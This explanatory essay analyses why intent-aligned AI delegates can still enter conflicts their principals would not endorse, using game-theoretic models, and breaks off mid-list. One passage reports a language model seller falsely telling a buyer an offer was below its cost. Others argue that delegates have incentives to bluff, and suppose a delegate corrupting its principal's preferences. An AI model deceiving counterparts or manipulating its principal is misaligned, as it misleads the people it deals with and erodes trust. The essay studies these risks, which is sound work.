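# Why intent-aligned AI systems can still cause conflict that their principals would not endorse

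## What intent alignment promises, and what counts as unendorsed conflict

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person, firm or state it acts for. A delegate is an AI system that deals with other parties on its principal's behalf, for example by negotiating a contract, trading on a market or advising on the use of force. Most thinking about alignment has concerned a single principal and a single AI system. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the traditional problem as getting one agent to reliably pursue one person's goals, and adds that this problem is still open but is not the only one. Delegates also deal with other delegates, whose principals have different goals. Two delegates can each serve their principals faithfully and still start a conflict that both principals would have wanted to avoid.

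Early versions of such delegates already exist. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described groups of AI agents that trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, though they said such groups were still relatively rare. They also warned that aligning each agent with its own actor is not enough to prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge.

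Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) had already examined the same concern at length in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Their sequence of posts came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI could bring. They wanted to establish whether research aimed specifically at conflict between AI systems is needed, since it would be redundant if alignment alone prevented every conflict that principals would reject. They argued that alignment may not prevent all such conflicts. How widely their argument applies depends on what "alignment" means and what counts as a principal rejecting a conflict.

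### Trying and succeeding

The definition of intent alignment comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he used "intent alignment" as the more specific name for this property.

Christiano compared the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. This assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or know too little about H to see that the side effect matters. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The assistant is still aligned in all these cases, because the definition covers motives, not knowledge or ability.

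In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the store for apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was pursuing "what H wants" and was only mistaken about what that was. This is the *de dicto* reading of the definition. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to pursue what H in fact wants, which is oranges, so it would not count as aligned. The choice of reading matters much more when the decision is about war. A delegate that attacks a rival because it wrongly believes its principal prefers a fight to a compromise can be fully intent-aligned in Christiano's sense.

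He kept the definition narrow on purpose, because a broader one would include problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also called his definition extremely imprecise, and thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying".

On this account, an aligned system also tries to find out what H wants. Before buying the fruit, it should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying a question would be. It can get this wrong too, for instance by failing to see that H would not have minded being asked.

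Clifton and colleagues draw on Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) to explain what a system needs besides good intentions. Hubinger's overall goal is impact alignment, which means that an agent takes no actions we would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. He splits this goal into intent alignment and capability robustness. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible policy for the objective it appears to pursue would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it performs well on that objective once deployed, even in situations unlike its training. An agent with both properties is impact aligned.

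Some readers of Hubinger's post found the division unclear. One reviewer could not say in what sense an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system lacks capability robustness. Another commenter expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power and data, and saw no clear line between failures of capability and failures of objective.

Hubinger defines intent alignment by what the agent would do if it made no mistakes, while Christiano defines it by what the agent is trying to do. If we saw only its behaviour, a delegate that has misread its principal's attitude to fighting could look like a system with the wrong objective. Clifton and colleagues treat the misreading as a lack of capability, which fits Christiano's definition better because the delegate has the right aim but lacks a piece of knowledge.

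### A dispute over a prize worth 100

Suppose two principals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. They can divide it in any proportion, or their delegates can fight for the whole. Each side wins a fight with probability 0.5, and fighting costs each side 20, win or lose. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from a fight.

| Outcome | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, A wins | 80 | −20 | 60 |
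| Fight, B wins | −20 | 80 | 60 |
| Fight, on average | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Each side prefers getting more than 30 to fighting, so A's share can lie anywhere between 30 and 70. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting. The reasoning comes from the study of war between states, particularly political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

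In general, suppose the prize is worth *V*, A wins with probability *p*, fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and A's share in a settlement is *x*. A prefers the settlement when *x* > *pV* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it when *V* − *x* > (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, or *x* < *pV* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The distance between the two limits is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, here 40, which is the value that a fight would destroy. Making A stronger shifts the range but doesn't close it. If A won with probability 0.7, A would expect 50 from fighting and B would expect 10, so the range would run from 50 to 90. The formula assumes that both sides care only about their average payoff. A side that dislikes risk would settle for less than its expected 30, which would widen the range.

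A fight in this dispute is a costly conflict as Clifton defines the term in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post of the 2022 sequence. A conflict is costly if it is *ex post* inefficient, meaning that all the agents involved prefer another outcome to the one that came about. The comparison is with the actual result, so the average of 30 is not enough to show that a fight qualifies. If A fights and wins, A ends with 80 and B with −20, and both would have been better off with a settlement of 90 for A and 10 for B.

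Some fights are not costly in this sense. Suppose each side cared only about how far it finished ahead of the other. A fight would leave them level on average, and any split that put one side ahead would put the other behind, so no split would leave both better off than fighting. Clifton discusses two extreme cases, a purely spiteful agent that acts as though it aims to minimise another's payoff, and an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred terms. He thinks cases in which conflict is not costly to an agent are, on their face, quite unlikely.

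Suppose A and B have no such preferences, and each wants as much of the prize as possible at the least cost. Each has an intent-aligned delegate, and both delegates can calculate, as above, that an even split gives each principal 20 more than a fight would on average. This leaves the question of why two faithful delegates would ever fight.

### When a conflict is unendorsed

A costly fight need not be a failure on the delegate's part, because the principal may want one. Clifton and colleagues therefore concentrate on unendorsed conflict, which they define as conflict that the principal would not have endorsed on reflection at the time of the delegate's deployment. They rejected the simpler test of whether the principal approves when the delegate decides to fight, because it would not count two kinds of failure.

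One is a design mistake that later makes fighting rational. Suppose A's delegate, early in its working life, commits to an architecture that gives it no way to make a binding promise. A has no disputes at the time, and the choice seems harmless. Years later, the quarrel over the prize begins. B's side would accept an even split but cannot rely on A's side to honour it, and neither side can fix the defect in time. If the delegate asks its principal whether to fight, the principal may well agree, since every remaining peaceful option is worse. Yet the same principal, looking ahead from the day of deployment, would have rejected the path that led there. A test applied at the moment of fighting would miss this earlier mistake.

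The other is a principal whose preferences the AI has corrupted. A delegate that briefs its principal every day on a rival's conduct could turn a moderate principal into a vindictive one without intending to. For example, A might once have been content with 50 but now prefer a fight to any share below 80. B still expects 30 from fighting and will not accept less, so no available split would suit them both better than a fight. By A's new preferences, then, the fight is not wasteful, and A fully approves of it. It is still unendorsed, because the standard is what A would have endorsed at deployment, before the delegate's influence.

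Both differ from a war that the principal wants. If a ruler has thought the matter through and deploys a delegate to crush a neighbour whatever the consequences, the conflict is endorsed. The outcome may be terrible, but the delegate has done what intent alignment promises. Preventing such a war means changing what rulers want or what they can get away with, and better delegates would not help. Clifton and colleagues leave these cases out because they wanted to compare work on alignment with work on conflict, and neither can correct a principal's motives.

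The start of the sequence describes unendorsed conflict as the result of a series of decisions that *none* of the principals would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. The later, more exact wording refers to only one principal and one AI, so the two versions can classify the same conflict differently. If principal A would endorse a war and principal B would not, the war is unendorsed from B's side under the later wording, but A's endorsement excludes it under the earlier one. Cases that neither principal would have endorsed are the most useful for judging whether intent alignment is sufficient, because they can't be blamed on one aggressive principal.

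"On reflection" is harder to define. An order does not prove endorsement, because a principal may give it in anger and reject it after a night's sleep. It is unclear how long the reflection should last or what information the principal should have. Clifton and colleagues concede that their definition is vague, but say they found no easy way to do without the idea. They try to use only examples in which the principal would obviously reject the conflict after thinking it over, even if the principal approved of it at the time. This is reasonable for showing that the failure is possible, but less satisfactory for judging a disputed case.

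### The fault tree

Clifton and colleagues use a fault tree to show how unendorsed conflict can arise. A fault tree is a safety engineering diagram that puts an unwanted event at the top and the conditions that lead to it underneath. Two intent-aligned systems can end up in unendorsed conflict only if both of the following conditions hold.

1. The capabilities needed to avoid the conflict are deficient in at least one of two ways:
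   - A delegate lacks a cooperative capability, that is, the ability to avoid conflict that is costly by its own lights when avoiding it is rational. The main sources of trouble here are private information, commitment inability and incompatible commitments.
   - A delegate has misread its principal's cooperation-relevant preferences, which include both how bad a particular conflict would be and how to reason about bargaining.
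2. Consultation between the delegate and its principal does not prevent the conflict.

The first condition is Hubinger's capability robustness, limited to the capabilities that matter in a dispute. A delegate can be excellent at most things and still lack these. The second condition follows from Christiano's picture of an assistant that asks its principal when the stakes are high, as they are when it is deciding whether to start a destructive fight.

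It matters that the tree requires both. Suppose A's delegate wrongly believes that its principal would rather fight than accept less than 75. B will not accept less than 30, so the delegate sees no acceptable settlement and prepares to attack. If the delegate checks first and its principal replies that 50 would be fine, the error does no harm. The fight happens only if the delegate doesn't ask, the answer comes too late, or the principal gives an answer that it would not have endorsed at deployment. The principal stranded by an old design mistake and the one with corrupted preferences would both give this last kind of answer, by telling the delegate to go ahead.

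The tree does not show how likely these conflicts are. Clifton and colleagues claim only that the conditions may sometimes hold. They expect the main disagreement to be about the likelihood and scale of the different conflicts, since few would deny that such conflicts are possible.

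## Why serving each principal perfectly does not secure a good joint outcome

Two delegates can end up in a costly conflict even if neither has failed its principal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguished two kinds of failure when AI systems act for people. In a control failure, a delegate does not act in line with its own principal's preferences. In a cooperation failure, the delegates work badly together, even if each follows its principal closely. Intent alignment concerns control, and their results show how much principals can lose when control is perfect but cooperation is missing.

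### The agent game and the principal game

A delegation game is a formal model in which delegates choose the actions and principals receive their own payoffs. It consists of two games with the same possible actions. The agent game specifies each delegate's payoff, by the delegate's own measure, for every combination of actions, and the principal game specifies each principal's payoff for the same combinations.

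Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn or a beachfront road, and congestion makes either road a worse choice if both cars take it.

| Routes | Car 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Car 1 autobahn, car 2 beachfront | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 autobahn | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
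| Both take the beachfront | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. They would have got 4 and 6 if car 1 had taken the beachfront road. Better control would be enough in this case, because passenger 1 never does worse on the beachfront road and passenger 2 never does worse on the autobahn. Two cars that shared their passengers' preferences could reach the best result without any agreement.

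Welfare in this model is the average payoff across the group. Maximal welfare is the highest average that any outcome can give. Ideal welfare is what the average would be if everyone could have their own favourite outcome at once. In the dispute over the prize worth 100, maximal welfare is 50, because any peaceful division gives the two principals 100 in total. Ideal welfare is 100, because each principal would most like the whole prize, but no delegate can deliver that to both.

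### Four measures

Individual alignment (IA) compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's. The same preferences can appear on different numerical scales, much as the same temperature can appear in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sourbut and colleagues therefore shift and rescale both sets of payoffs to a standard form before measuring the distance between them:

IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between the delegate's and the principal's rescaled payoffs)

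The value is 1 when preferences are identical and 0 when they are exactly opposite. In the worked calculation, it is 1/3 for car 1 and 5/6 for car 2.

An individual alignment score of 1 requires more than intent alignment. Christiano's apple-buying assistant is intent-aligned but would score below 1, because the preferences it acts on differ from its principal's. So any loss that remains when every AI scores 1 can't come from an AI misunderstanding what its principal wants.

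Individual capability (IC) is a delegate's skill at getting what it wants, given what the others do:

IC = (payoff obtained − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If A's delegate could get anything from 0 to 50 against B's current behaviour and gets 45, its capability is 0.9. A delegate that scores 1 is making its best response to the others. When every delegate scores 1, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no delegate can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

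Collective alignment (CA) measures how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another. Sourbut and colleagues imagine an extra delegate that cares only about the group's welfare, and measure how far each real delegate's preferences are from those of the imaginary one. They then average these distances, giving more weight to delegates with stronger preferences. A value of 1 means that all the delegates want the same thing, but the two cars score only 1/3.

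Collective capability (CC) is the delegates' success in doing better together than self-interested play would allow. The starting point is the worst equilibrium of the agent game, with welfare *w*<sub>eq</sub>, and the target is maximal welfare, *w*<sub>max</sub>. When every delegate has perfect individual capability, a group with collective capability CC achieves at least

*w*<sub>eq</sub> + CC × (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>eq</sub>)

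The cars have an equilibrium welfare of 3 and a maximal welfare of 4, so a value of 0.5 would guarantee them an average of 3.5. The formula does not specify how delegates achieve this, but they might use commitments, communication, norms or institutions.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that each measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Raising individual alignment to 1 therefore does not guarantee any level of collective capability.

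### Obedient delegates in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose A and B leave the prize aside and send their delegates to play the following game, where A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
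| **A's delegate cooperates** | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's delegate cooperates, A's delegate gets 100 by defecting and 99 by cooperating. If B's delegate defects, A's gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A's delegate does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true of B's. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and this conflict leaves each principal with 1 when mutual cooperation would have given each 99. Yet each delegate has exactly its principal's preferences and responds to the other as well as it can, so both score 1 for individual alignment and 1 for individual capability.

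Sourbut and colleagues express the loss as a share of the distance between ideal welfare and the welfare that would result if everyone got their own worst outcome:

(maximal welfare − actual welfare) / (ideal welfare − worst welfare) = (99 − 1) / (100 − 0) = 0.98

Their Lemma 2 generalises the example. On a scale from 0 to 1, let mutual cooperation give each side 1 − *x*/2 and mutual defection give each *x*/2, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other side gets 0 (the table uses *x* = 0.02). Mutual defection then leaves each side 1 − *x* worse off than mutual cooperation. Since *x* can be as small as we like, perfectly obedient and individually capable delegates can lose almost everything there was to gain.

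The fight over the prize is much milder on this scale. If we count a fight as worth its average of 30 to each side, the loss is (50 − 30) / (100 − 0) = 0.2. Lemma 2 proves that a game with a nearly total loss exists, but not how often delegates would meet one.

A delegate can be perfectly capable and still end up with 1 out of a possible 99, because individual capability covers only how well it plays the game it is given. The ability to change the game, for example by signing a binding contract, would count towards collective capability, which is 0 here. Clifton and his colleagues on the 2022 sequence included this kind of ability in what an aligned system needs to avoid conflict. The lemma therefore does not contradict Hubinger's claim that intent alignment and capability robustness together are enough, but it shows that capability has to include more than skilful self-interest.

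### Nearly shared goals and small mistakes

The problem can persist even when the delegates want almost the same things. Sourbut and colleagues prove this in Lemma 4 with a version of the Traveller's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains a little by going one step lower than the other.

In one game with 99 possible actions, each principal gets 99 if both delegates choose the top action. If one delegate chooses the next action down instead, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 97. If both drop one step, each principal gets 98, and either delegate can again gain for its principal by going one step lower. Actions more than one step apart give both principals 0. The only equilibrium is at the bottom, where each principal gets 1.

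The normalised loss is again 0.98, although the two principals' payoffs differ by at most 3 in every outcome. As the number of actions grows, both collective alignment and the loss approach 1. Each delegate has only a small incentive to undercut the other, but that incentive persists until both reach the lowest action. Even delegates with identical goals can do badly if several equilibria exist and they settle on a poor one.

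Small errors can do similar damage. In another game, which Sourbut and colleagues use for Lemma 5, the only exact equilibrium gives everyone their ideal outcome, but delegates that fall slightly short of a best response can end up near the worst outcome. Suppose the payoffs are scaled so that each delegate gets 100 in the good equilibrium, and both choose an inferior action that gives them 0.9 each. Given the other's choice, neither could get more than 1 by changing its own, so both achieve 90% of what is available to them. They are quite good players by the measure of individual capability, but each gets less than 1% of what it would get in the good equilibrium. Small mistakes do less damage in many other games, and they cause only small losses of welfare if every near-equilibrium lies close to an exact one.

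### What would secure a good outcome

Proposition 3 covers the case where the delegates do have the missing capability. If individual and collective capability are both perfect, the delegates reach the maximal welfare of the agent game. If individual alignment is also perfect, the result is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning no other outcome would make one better off without making another worse off. This rules out mutual defection. It also rules out a fight over the prize, if we treat the fight as an outcome worth 30 to each side.

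A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be very one-sided. Suppose B's delegate ranks every outcome exactly as B does but records each unit of the prize as 2 points, while A's delegate records it as 1. Both have perfect individual alignment, because rescaling does not change preferences. If the delegates maximise the average of their two scores, they will give the entire prize to B, leaving A with 0 when A could have expected 30 from a fight.

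Proposition 3 therefore also requires a fairness condition to guarantee the principals maximal welfare. The ratio of the strength of a principal's preferences to the strength of its delegate's preferences must be the same for every pair, so that the delegates weigh gains and losses between principals in the same way as the principals' welfare measure. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that unequal ratios could come from the principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods, or what each side can produce with extra resources.

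The fairness condition doesn't protect A in this case. Every peaceful split has the same average, 50, so a split of 100 to 0 counts as maximal welfare even with equal weights. The model doesn't require a settlement to lie in the bargaining range, so a delegate that serves A would have good reason to reject some outcomes that count as perfect cooperation.

If all four measures equal 1, the principals all want the same thing and all get it, but principals in a dispute want different things. Sourbut and colleagues show that the gap between ideal and maximal welfare is at most a constant times 1 − CA. More obedient or more skilful delegates cannot close this gap, because it comes from the principals' conflict of interest.

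Theorem 1 bounds the rest of the loss. The principals' welfare regret, which is the difference between their maximal welfare and the welfare they actually get, is at most the sum of four terms.

| Term | Where the loss comes from | Value in the Prisoner's Dilemma above |
|---|---|---|
| (4*K*/*n*) × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>) | Delegates' preferences differ from their principals' | 0 |
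| *r* × (*w*<sub>eq</sub> − *w*<sub>approx</sub>) | Delegates respond imperfectly to one another | 0 |
| *r* × (1 − CC)(*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>eq</sub>) | Delegates fail to improve on the equilibrium together | 98 × (1 − CC) |
| *R* | Delegates weigh the principals' interests differently from the principals' welfare measure | 0 |

Here *n* is the number of principals, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on how we measure distance between preferences. The factor *r* converts payoffs from the delegates' scale to the principals', and equals 1 in the example. *w*<sub>approx</sub> is the lowest welfare that can result when each delegate falls short of a best response by as much as its individual capability allows. The remainder *R* is zero if the fairness condition holds or if collective alignment is perfect.

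For the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the term for collective capability (CC) remains. When CC is 0, the principals can lose up to 98 each on average, which is their loss under mutual defection. The limit falls to 49 when CC is 0.5 and to 0 when CC is 1. Further work on individual alignment would not change these limits.

### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations to see how the principals' welfare changed with each measure. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random delegation games with about ten outcomes each, found which outcomes delegates with the given capabilities could reach, and recorded the principals' mean welfare across those outcomes.

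Welfare rose with all four measures. Alignment mattered more than capabilities in these games, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easier when there are few outcomes. Collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when other conditions were good. Welfare depended on the measures in broadly the same way in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the fixed measures set anywhere from 0 to 1. The theoretical limits became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

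These simulations check the mathematics more than they test how delegates behave. The program selected outcomes that matched a chosen level of capability, rather than training delegates and having them negotiate, so some link between capability and welfare was built in. The finding that alignment mattered more also needs further evidence before it can be applied to disputes, since random payoffs do not reproduce the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma or a fight over a prize.

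In a separate experiment, Sourbut and colleagues tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from limited data. Using samples from 100 random games of various sizes, they found alignment far easier to estimate than capabilities. An observer who sees the payoffs can compare preferences directly. To judge capabilities, the observer must also know what else the delegates could have achieved and see them act both alone and together. This is a problem for anyone vetting delegates before deployment, because the obedient delegates in the Prisoner's Dilemma lacked collective capability.

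### Whether the principals would have endorsed the loss

Suppose A's delegate asks for permission before it defects. A looks at the payoffs and agrees, since defecting leaves A better off whatever B's delegate does. B's delegate also asks, and B agrees for the same reason. Both principals regret the result, but neither would have wanted its delegate to choose differently in that position.

Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about treating the ability to cooperate as part of the game itself. On that view, defecting is the "only thing to do" in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents with better cooperative capabilities would not be facing one. They kept collective capability as a separate measure to avoid mixing it up with collective alignment. The footnote still matters for judging the lemma, because on that view any mistake would lie in the design of the delegates rather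 than in their decision to defect.

Whether a conflict is unendorsed depends on the principals' preferences at deployment, when A would much prefer a delegate that can secure 99 to one that will be stuck with 1. In his companion post, Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues that shows when the better outcome is possible. It applies to games without private information in which the players can make conditional commitments and coordinate any random choices. A conditional commitment binds one side only if the other side is bound too. Players with these abilities can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Each side in the Prisoner's Dilemma can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting, so mutual cooperation, which gives each side 99, qualifies. Programs that read each other's code before acting are one possible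 way to make such commitments.

The loss is therefore unendorsed only if better-designed delegates could have avoided the dilemma. This is clearest when A and B could have signed an enforceable contract in person but sent delegates that could not. Delegation then created the problem, and both principals would have rejected the design if they had foreseen the loss. If nobody could have made cooperation binding, A and B would have faced the same dilemma without any AI system. The loss would be just as large, but it would not be due to a fault in the delegates.

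There are also intermediate cases, such as when A's delegate can bind itself but B's can't. A promise from A's delegate to cooperate unconditionally would then harm A, because B's delegate would defect and leave A with 0. Whether A can blame its delegate's design therefore depends partly on what B chose to deploy.

### The limits of the model

In the model, each principal has exactly one delegate. In practice, several delegates may work for one firm, or one delegate may answer to a board whose members disagree. The model also fixes the principals in advance, and Sourbut and colleagues did not examine how principals would respond to each other's choice of delegate. Their analysis therefore does not cover a principal who picks a tough negotiator to frighten the other side.

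Sourbut and colleagues worked with games in strategic form, which list the players' complete strategies and the resulting payoffs. They left more structured models, which could represent particular kinds of interaction in detail, to future work. They did not use real AI systems in any of their experiments, so they do not estimate how often deployed delegates would have high individual alignment and low collective capability.

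The assumption of full delegation matters most for unendorsed conflict. Only the delegates can act in the model, so a principal cannot step in, change an instruction or call the other principal. This leaves out consultation, the second condition in the fault tree. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, the omission matters little if each principal can only cooperate or defect, because each would approve the defection, but it matters a lot if the principals can talk to each other and sign a contract that their delegates could not.

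## Hidden strength and resolve: how a faithful delegate gambles on a fight

Both delegates in the Prisoner's Dilemma know every payoff. In most disputes, though, each side knows things about its own forces, money and patience that its rival does not. This private information about strength or willingness to fight can lead even a perfectly obedient and rational delegate into conflict.

Fearon examined two common accounts of how this happens between states. On one account, wars begin when both sides overrate their chances. If A and B were each certain of winning the prize worth 100, each would value a fight at 100 − 20 = 80, and no split could give both of them 80. On the other account, a state challenges a rival because it underestimates the rival's willingness to fight. Fearon thought both accounts were incomplete, because the two sides could talk. There is only one true probability that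 A wins, so rational opponents who disagree about it should realise that someone is mistaken and compare what they know. Ignorance can therefore explain a war only if something stops the two sides from sharing their information. Fearon argued that they fail to share it because each has an incentive to misrepresent its position.

### A demand worth the risk

Suppose that, in the dispute over the prize, A no longer knows what a fight would cost B. The cost is 40 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. A still wins a fight with probability 0.5, at a cost of 20 to itself. A high-cost B expects 50 − 40 = 10 from a fight, so it will let A take up to 90. A low-cost B expects 50 − 5 = 45, so it will let A take up to 55. A's delegate makes a single demand, and B's delegate either accepts it or fights.

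| A's demand | If B's cost is 40 (probability 0.6) | If B's cost is 5 (probability 0.4) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | B accepts, A gets 90 | B fights, A expects 30 | 66 |
| 55 | B accepts, A gets 55 | B accepts, A gets 55 | 55 |

A faithful delegate demands 90, because its expected value is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66, more than the certain 55 from the safe demand. This leads to a fight 40% of the time. Compared with the safe demand, the delegate gains 35 if B's cost is high and loses 25 if it is low, so demanding 90 is better on average whenever the probability of a high cost is above 25/60, or about 42%.

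Any split that gives A between 30 and 55 would be better for both sides than a fight, however much the fight would harm B. A's delegate demands 90 instead because it acts for A alone. Compared with demanding 55, this raises A's average payoff by 11 and lowers B's by 21, from 45 to 24. The difference of 10 is the average value that fights destroy.

The delegate reasons in the same way whether its demand leads to peace or to a fight. Similarly, *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war between states, so explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A single fight therefore gives a principal weak evidence that its delegate chose badly.

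### Why talking does not help

B's delegate could try to prevent the fight by announcing B's cost. But if A believed such announcements, a high-cost B would gain by claiming a cost of 5. A would lower its demand to 55, and B would keep 45 instead of 10. Since both types of B would make the same claim, A learns nothing from it and demands 90 anyway, so a low-cost B ends up in a fight even when it tells the truth.

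Even an intent-aligned delegate has a reason to conceal and bluff, unless its principal also values honesty. A delegate that always admitted a cost of 40 would give away 35 that its principal could have kept if A had believed the cost was lower.

A fight can also start because an opponent that is not tough bluffs. Suppose A demands 80 and B's cost of fighting is 40. B would keep 20 by accepting and expects 10 from a fight, but it would keep 45 if it refused and A lowered its demand to 55. Refusing is worthwhile for B if the chance of A backing down is above 10/35, or about 29%. If A fights instead, the two sides destroy 60 between them, and both would have been better off if B had accepted the original demand.

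*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bluff in a negotiation between two language models. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the item was worth 26.6 to the buyer, GPT-5.1. Neither model had access to the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6, then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer used this claim to estimate the seller's cost and went no higher than 26. The seller rejected that offer too, and both got nothing.

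Erdogan and colleagues caution that this one example does not establish deceptive intent or show that the false claim changed the buyer's behaviour. The final rejection was itself a mistake, because the seller was answering the last message of the negotiation and gave up a profit of 3.6 with no chance of a better offer.

### When the principal would accept the gamble

Whether a fight over the prize is unendorsed depends on whether A would have accepted the gamble at deployment, before its delegate knew how the dispute would end. The demand for 90 leaves A with 90 in 60% of cases, 80 in 20% and −20 in 20%. A principal that cares only about its average payoff would have chosen this over a certain 55, so it endorsed the policy that led to the fight, even though it may regret the fight itself.

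B's principal may have no complaint against its delegate either, because a low-cost B expects 45 from fighting and would keep only 10 by giving in. Both delegates can therefore make choices their principals endorse, even though the principals together lose 10 on average compared with the safe demand.

The fight is unendorsed if A would have rejected the gamble on reflection. The delegate could have misjudged the odds. If the evidence supported only a 30% chance that B's cost was high, demanding 90 would yield 48 on average, and the delegate should have asked for 55. The delegate could also have underrated the harm. If a loss of 20 would bankrupt the principal, a fight might be worth far less than 30 to it, and it would prefer the safe demand if that value were below 2.5.

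Even a delegate that judges the odds and the stakes correctly can end up in a fight that A would not endorse. A might have been able to deploy a delegate that could easily check B's cost before making a demand. In that case, the gamble is the best choice for the delegate A has, but A would have wanted a different delegate. The mistake is in the design, as it was with the delegate that could not make a binding promise.

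### Proof instead of talk

Announcements fail because a high-cost B can make the same ones as a low-cost B, but a high-cost B may be unable to fake proof. Suppose B's delegate can open records that nobody can forge, and A offers an even split to any opponent that proves a cost of 5. A low-cost B will disclose, because it gets 50 instead of the 45 it expects from a fight. A can then infer that a silent opponent has a cost of 40, and can safely demand 90. There is no fight, and A's average rises from 66 to 74 while B's rises from 24 to 26.

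This is an example of the unravelling argument, which Clifton attributes to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. When the opponent's cost of fighting could take many values, the type with the lowest cost discloses first, to avoid being mistaken for the others. The type with the next-lowest cost is then the toughest of those still silent, so it has the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the weakest type is left. It has nothing to gain from disclosure, but its silence reveals its cost anyway. In the dispute over the prize, the argument works only if A shares with B some of the value that peace saves. If A offered a proven low-cost B just 45, B would do no better by disclosing than by fighting.

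Unravelling can fail when the proof reveals more than B's cost. Suppose the records that prove it also expose a weakness in B's defences that A could exploit to raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. After disclosure, B would expect only 20 − 5 = 15 from a fight, so A could demand 85. A low-cost B does better to stay silent and fight for an expected 45. Silence therefore no longer shows that B's cost is high, and A faces the original gamble again.

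One solution is to reveal the cost while hiding the weakness. Clifton notes that such partial disclosure will often be worthwhile when full disclosure is not, but that it may be hard to limit what the other side learns.

Another solution is conditional disclosure, in which one side reveals its information only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. In Clifton's example, a state has two secrets, its military strength and a technology it does not want its rival to learn about. It reveals both on condition that the rival will not use its knowledge of the technology to harm it. The two then settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. For A and B, such a lottery would be worth 50 each, more than either would expect from a fight. Clifton also suggests that AI systems could make copies of themselves that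 inspect one another and send back only the information needed to reach a bargain.

Clifton reports that he and DiGiovanni found in a 2022 paper that an efficient equilibrium is always available if agents can disclose conditionally and make commitments. Unlike the unravelling argument, this result covers cases where unconditional disclosure would ruin one side. Clifton concludes that if agents do not disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't, not because they lack an incentive. However, the result does not guarantee that agents will settle on the efficient equilibrium when others exist.

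It may also be hard to put into practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical. The two sides' ways of implementing commitments may also be incompatible. Goldstein (2024), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures to be especially likely between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. A delegate could therefore be willing to prove its principal's resolve but have no proof that the other side can understand. It is also unclear whether delegates will become transparent enough before they can start destructive conflicts.

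### When no bargaining procedure is enough

If neither side can prove what it knows, a better bargaining procedure might still help, but there are limits to what any procedure can do. The best-known limit is a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It concerns a seller who privately knows what an item is worth to them and a buyer who privately knows what it is worth to them. Trade might benefit both, but neither can be sure of this in advance. Ideally, the procedure would meet four conditions:

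- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by misreporting its value.
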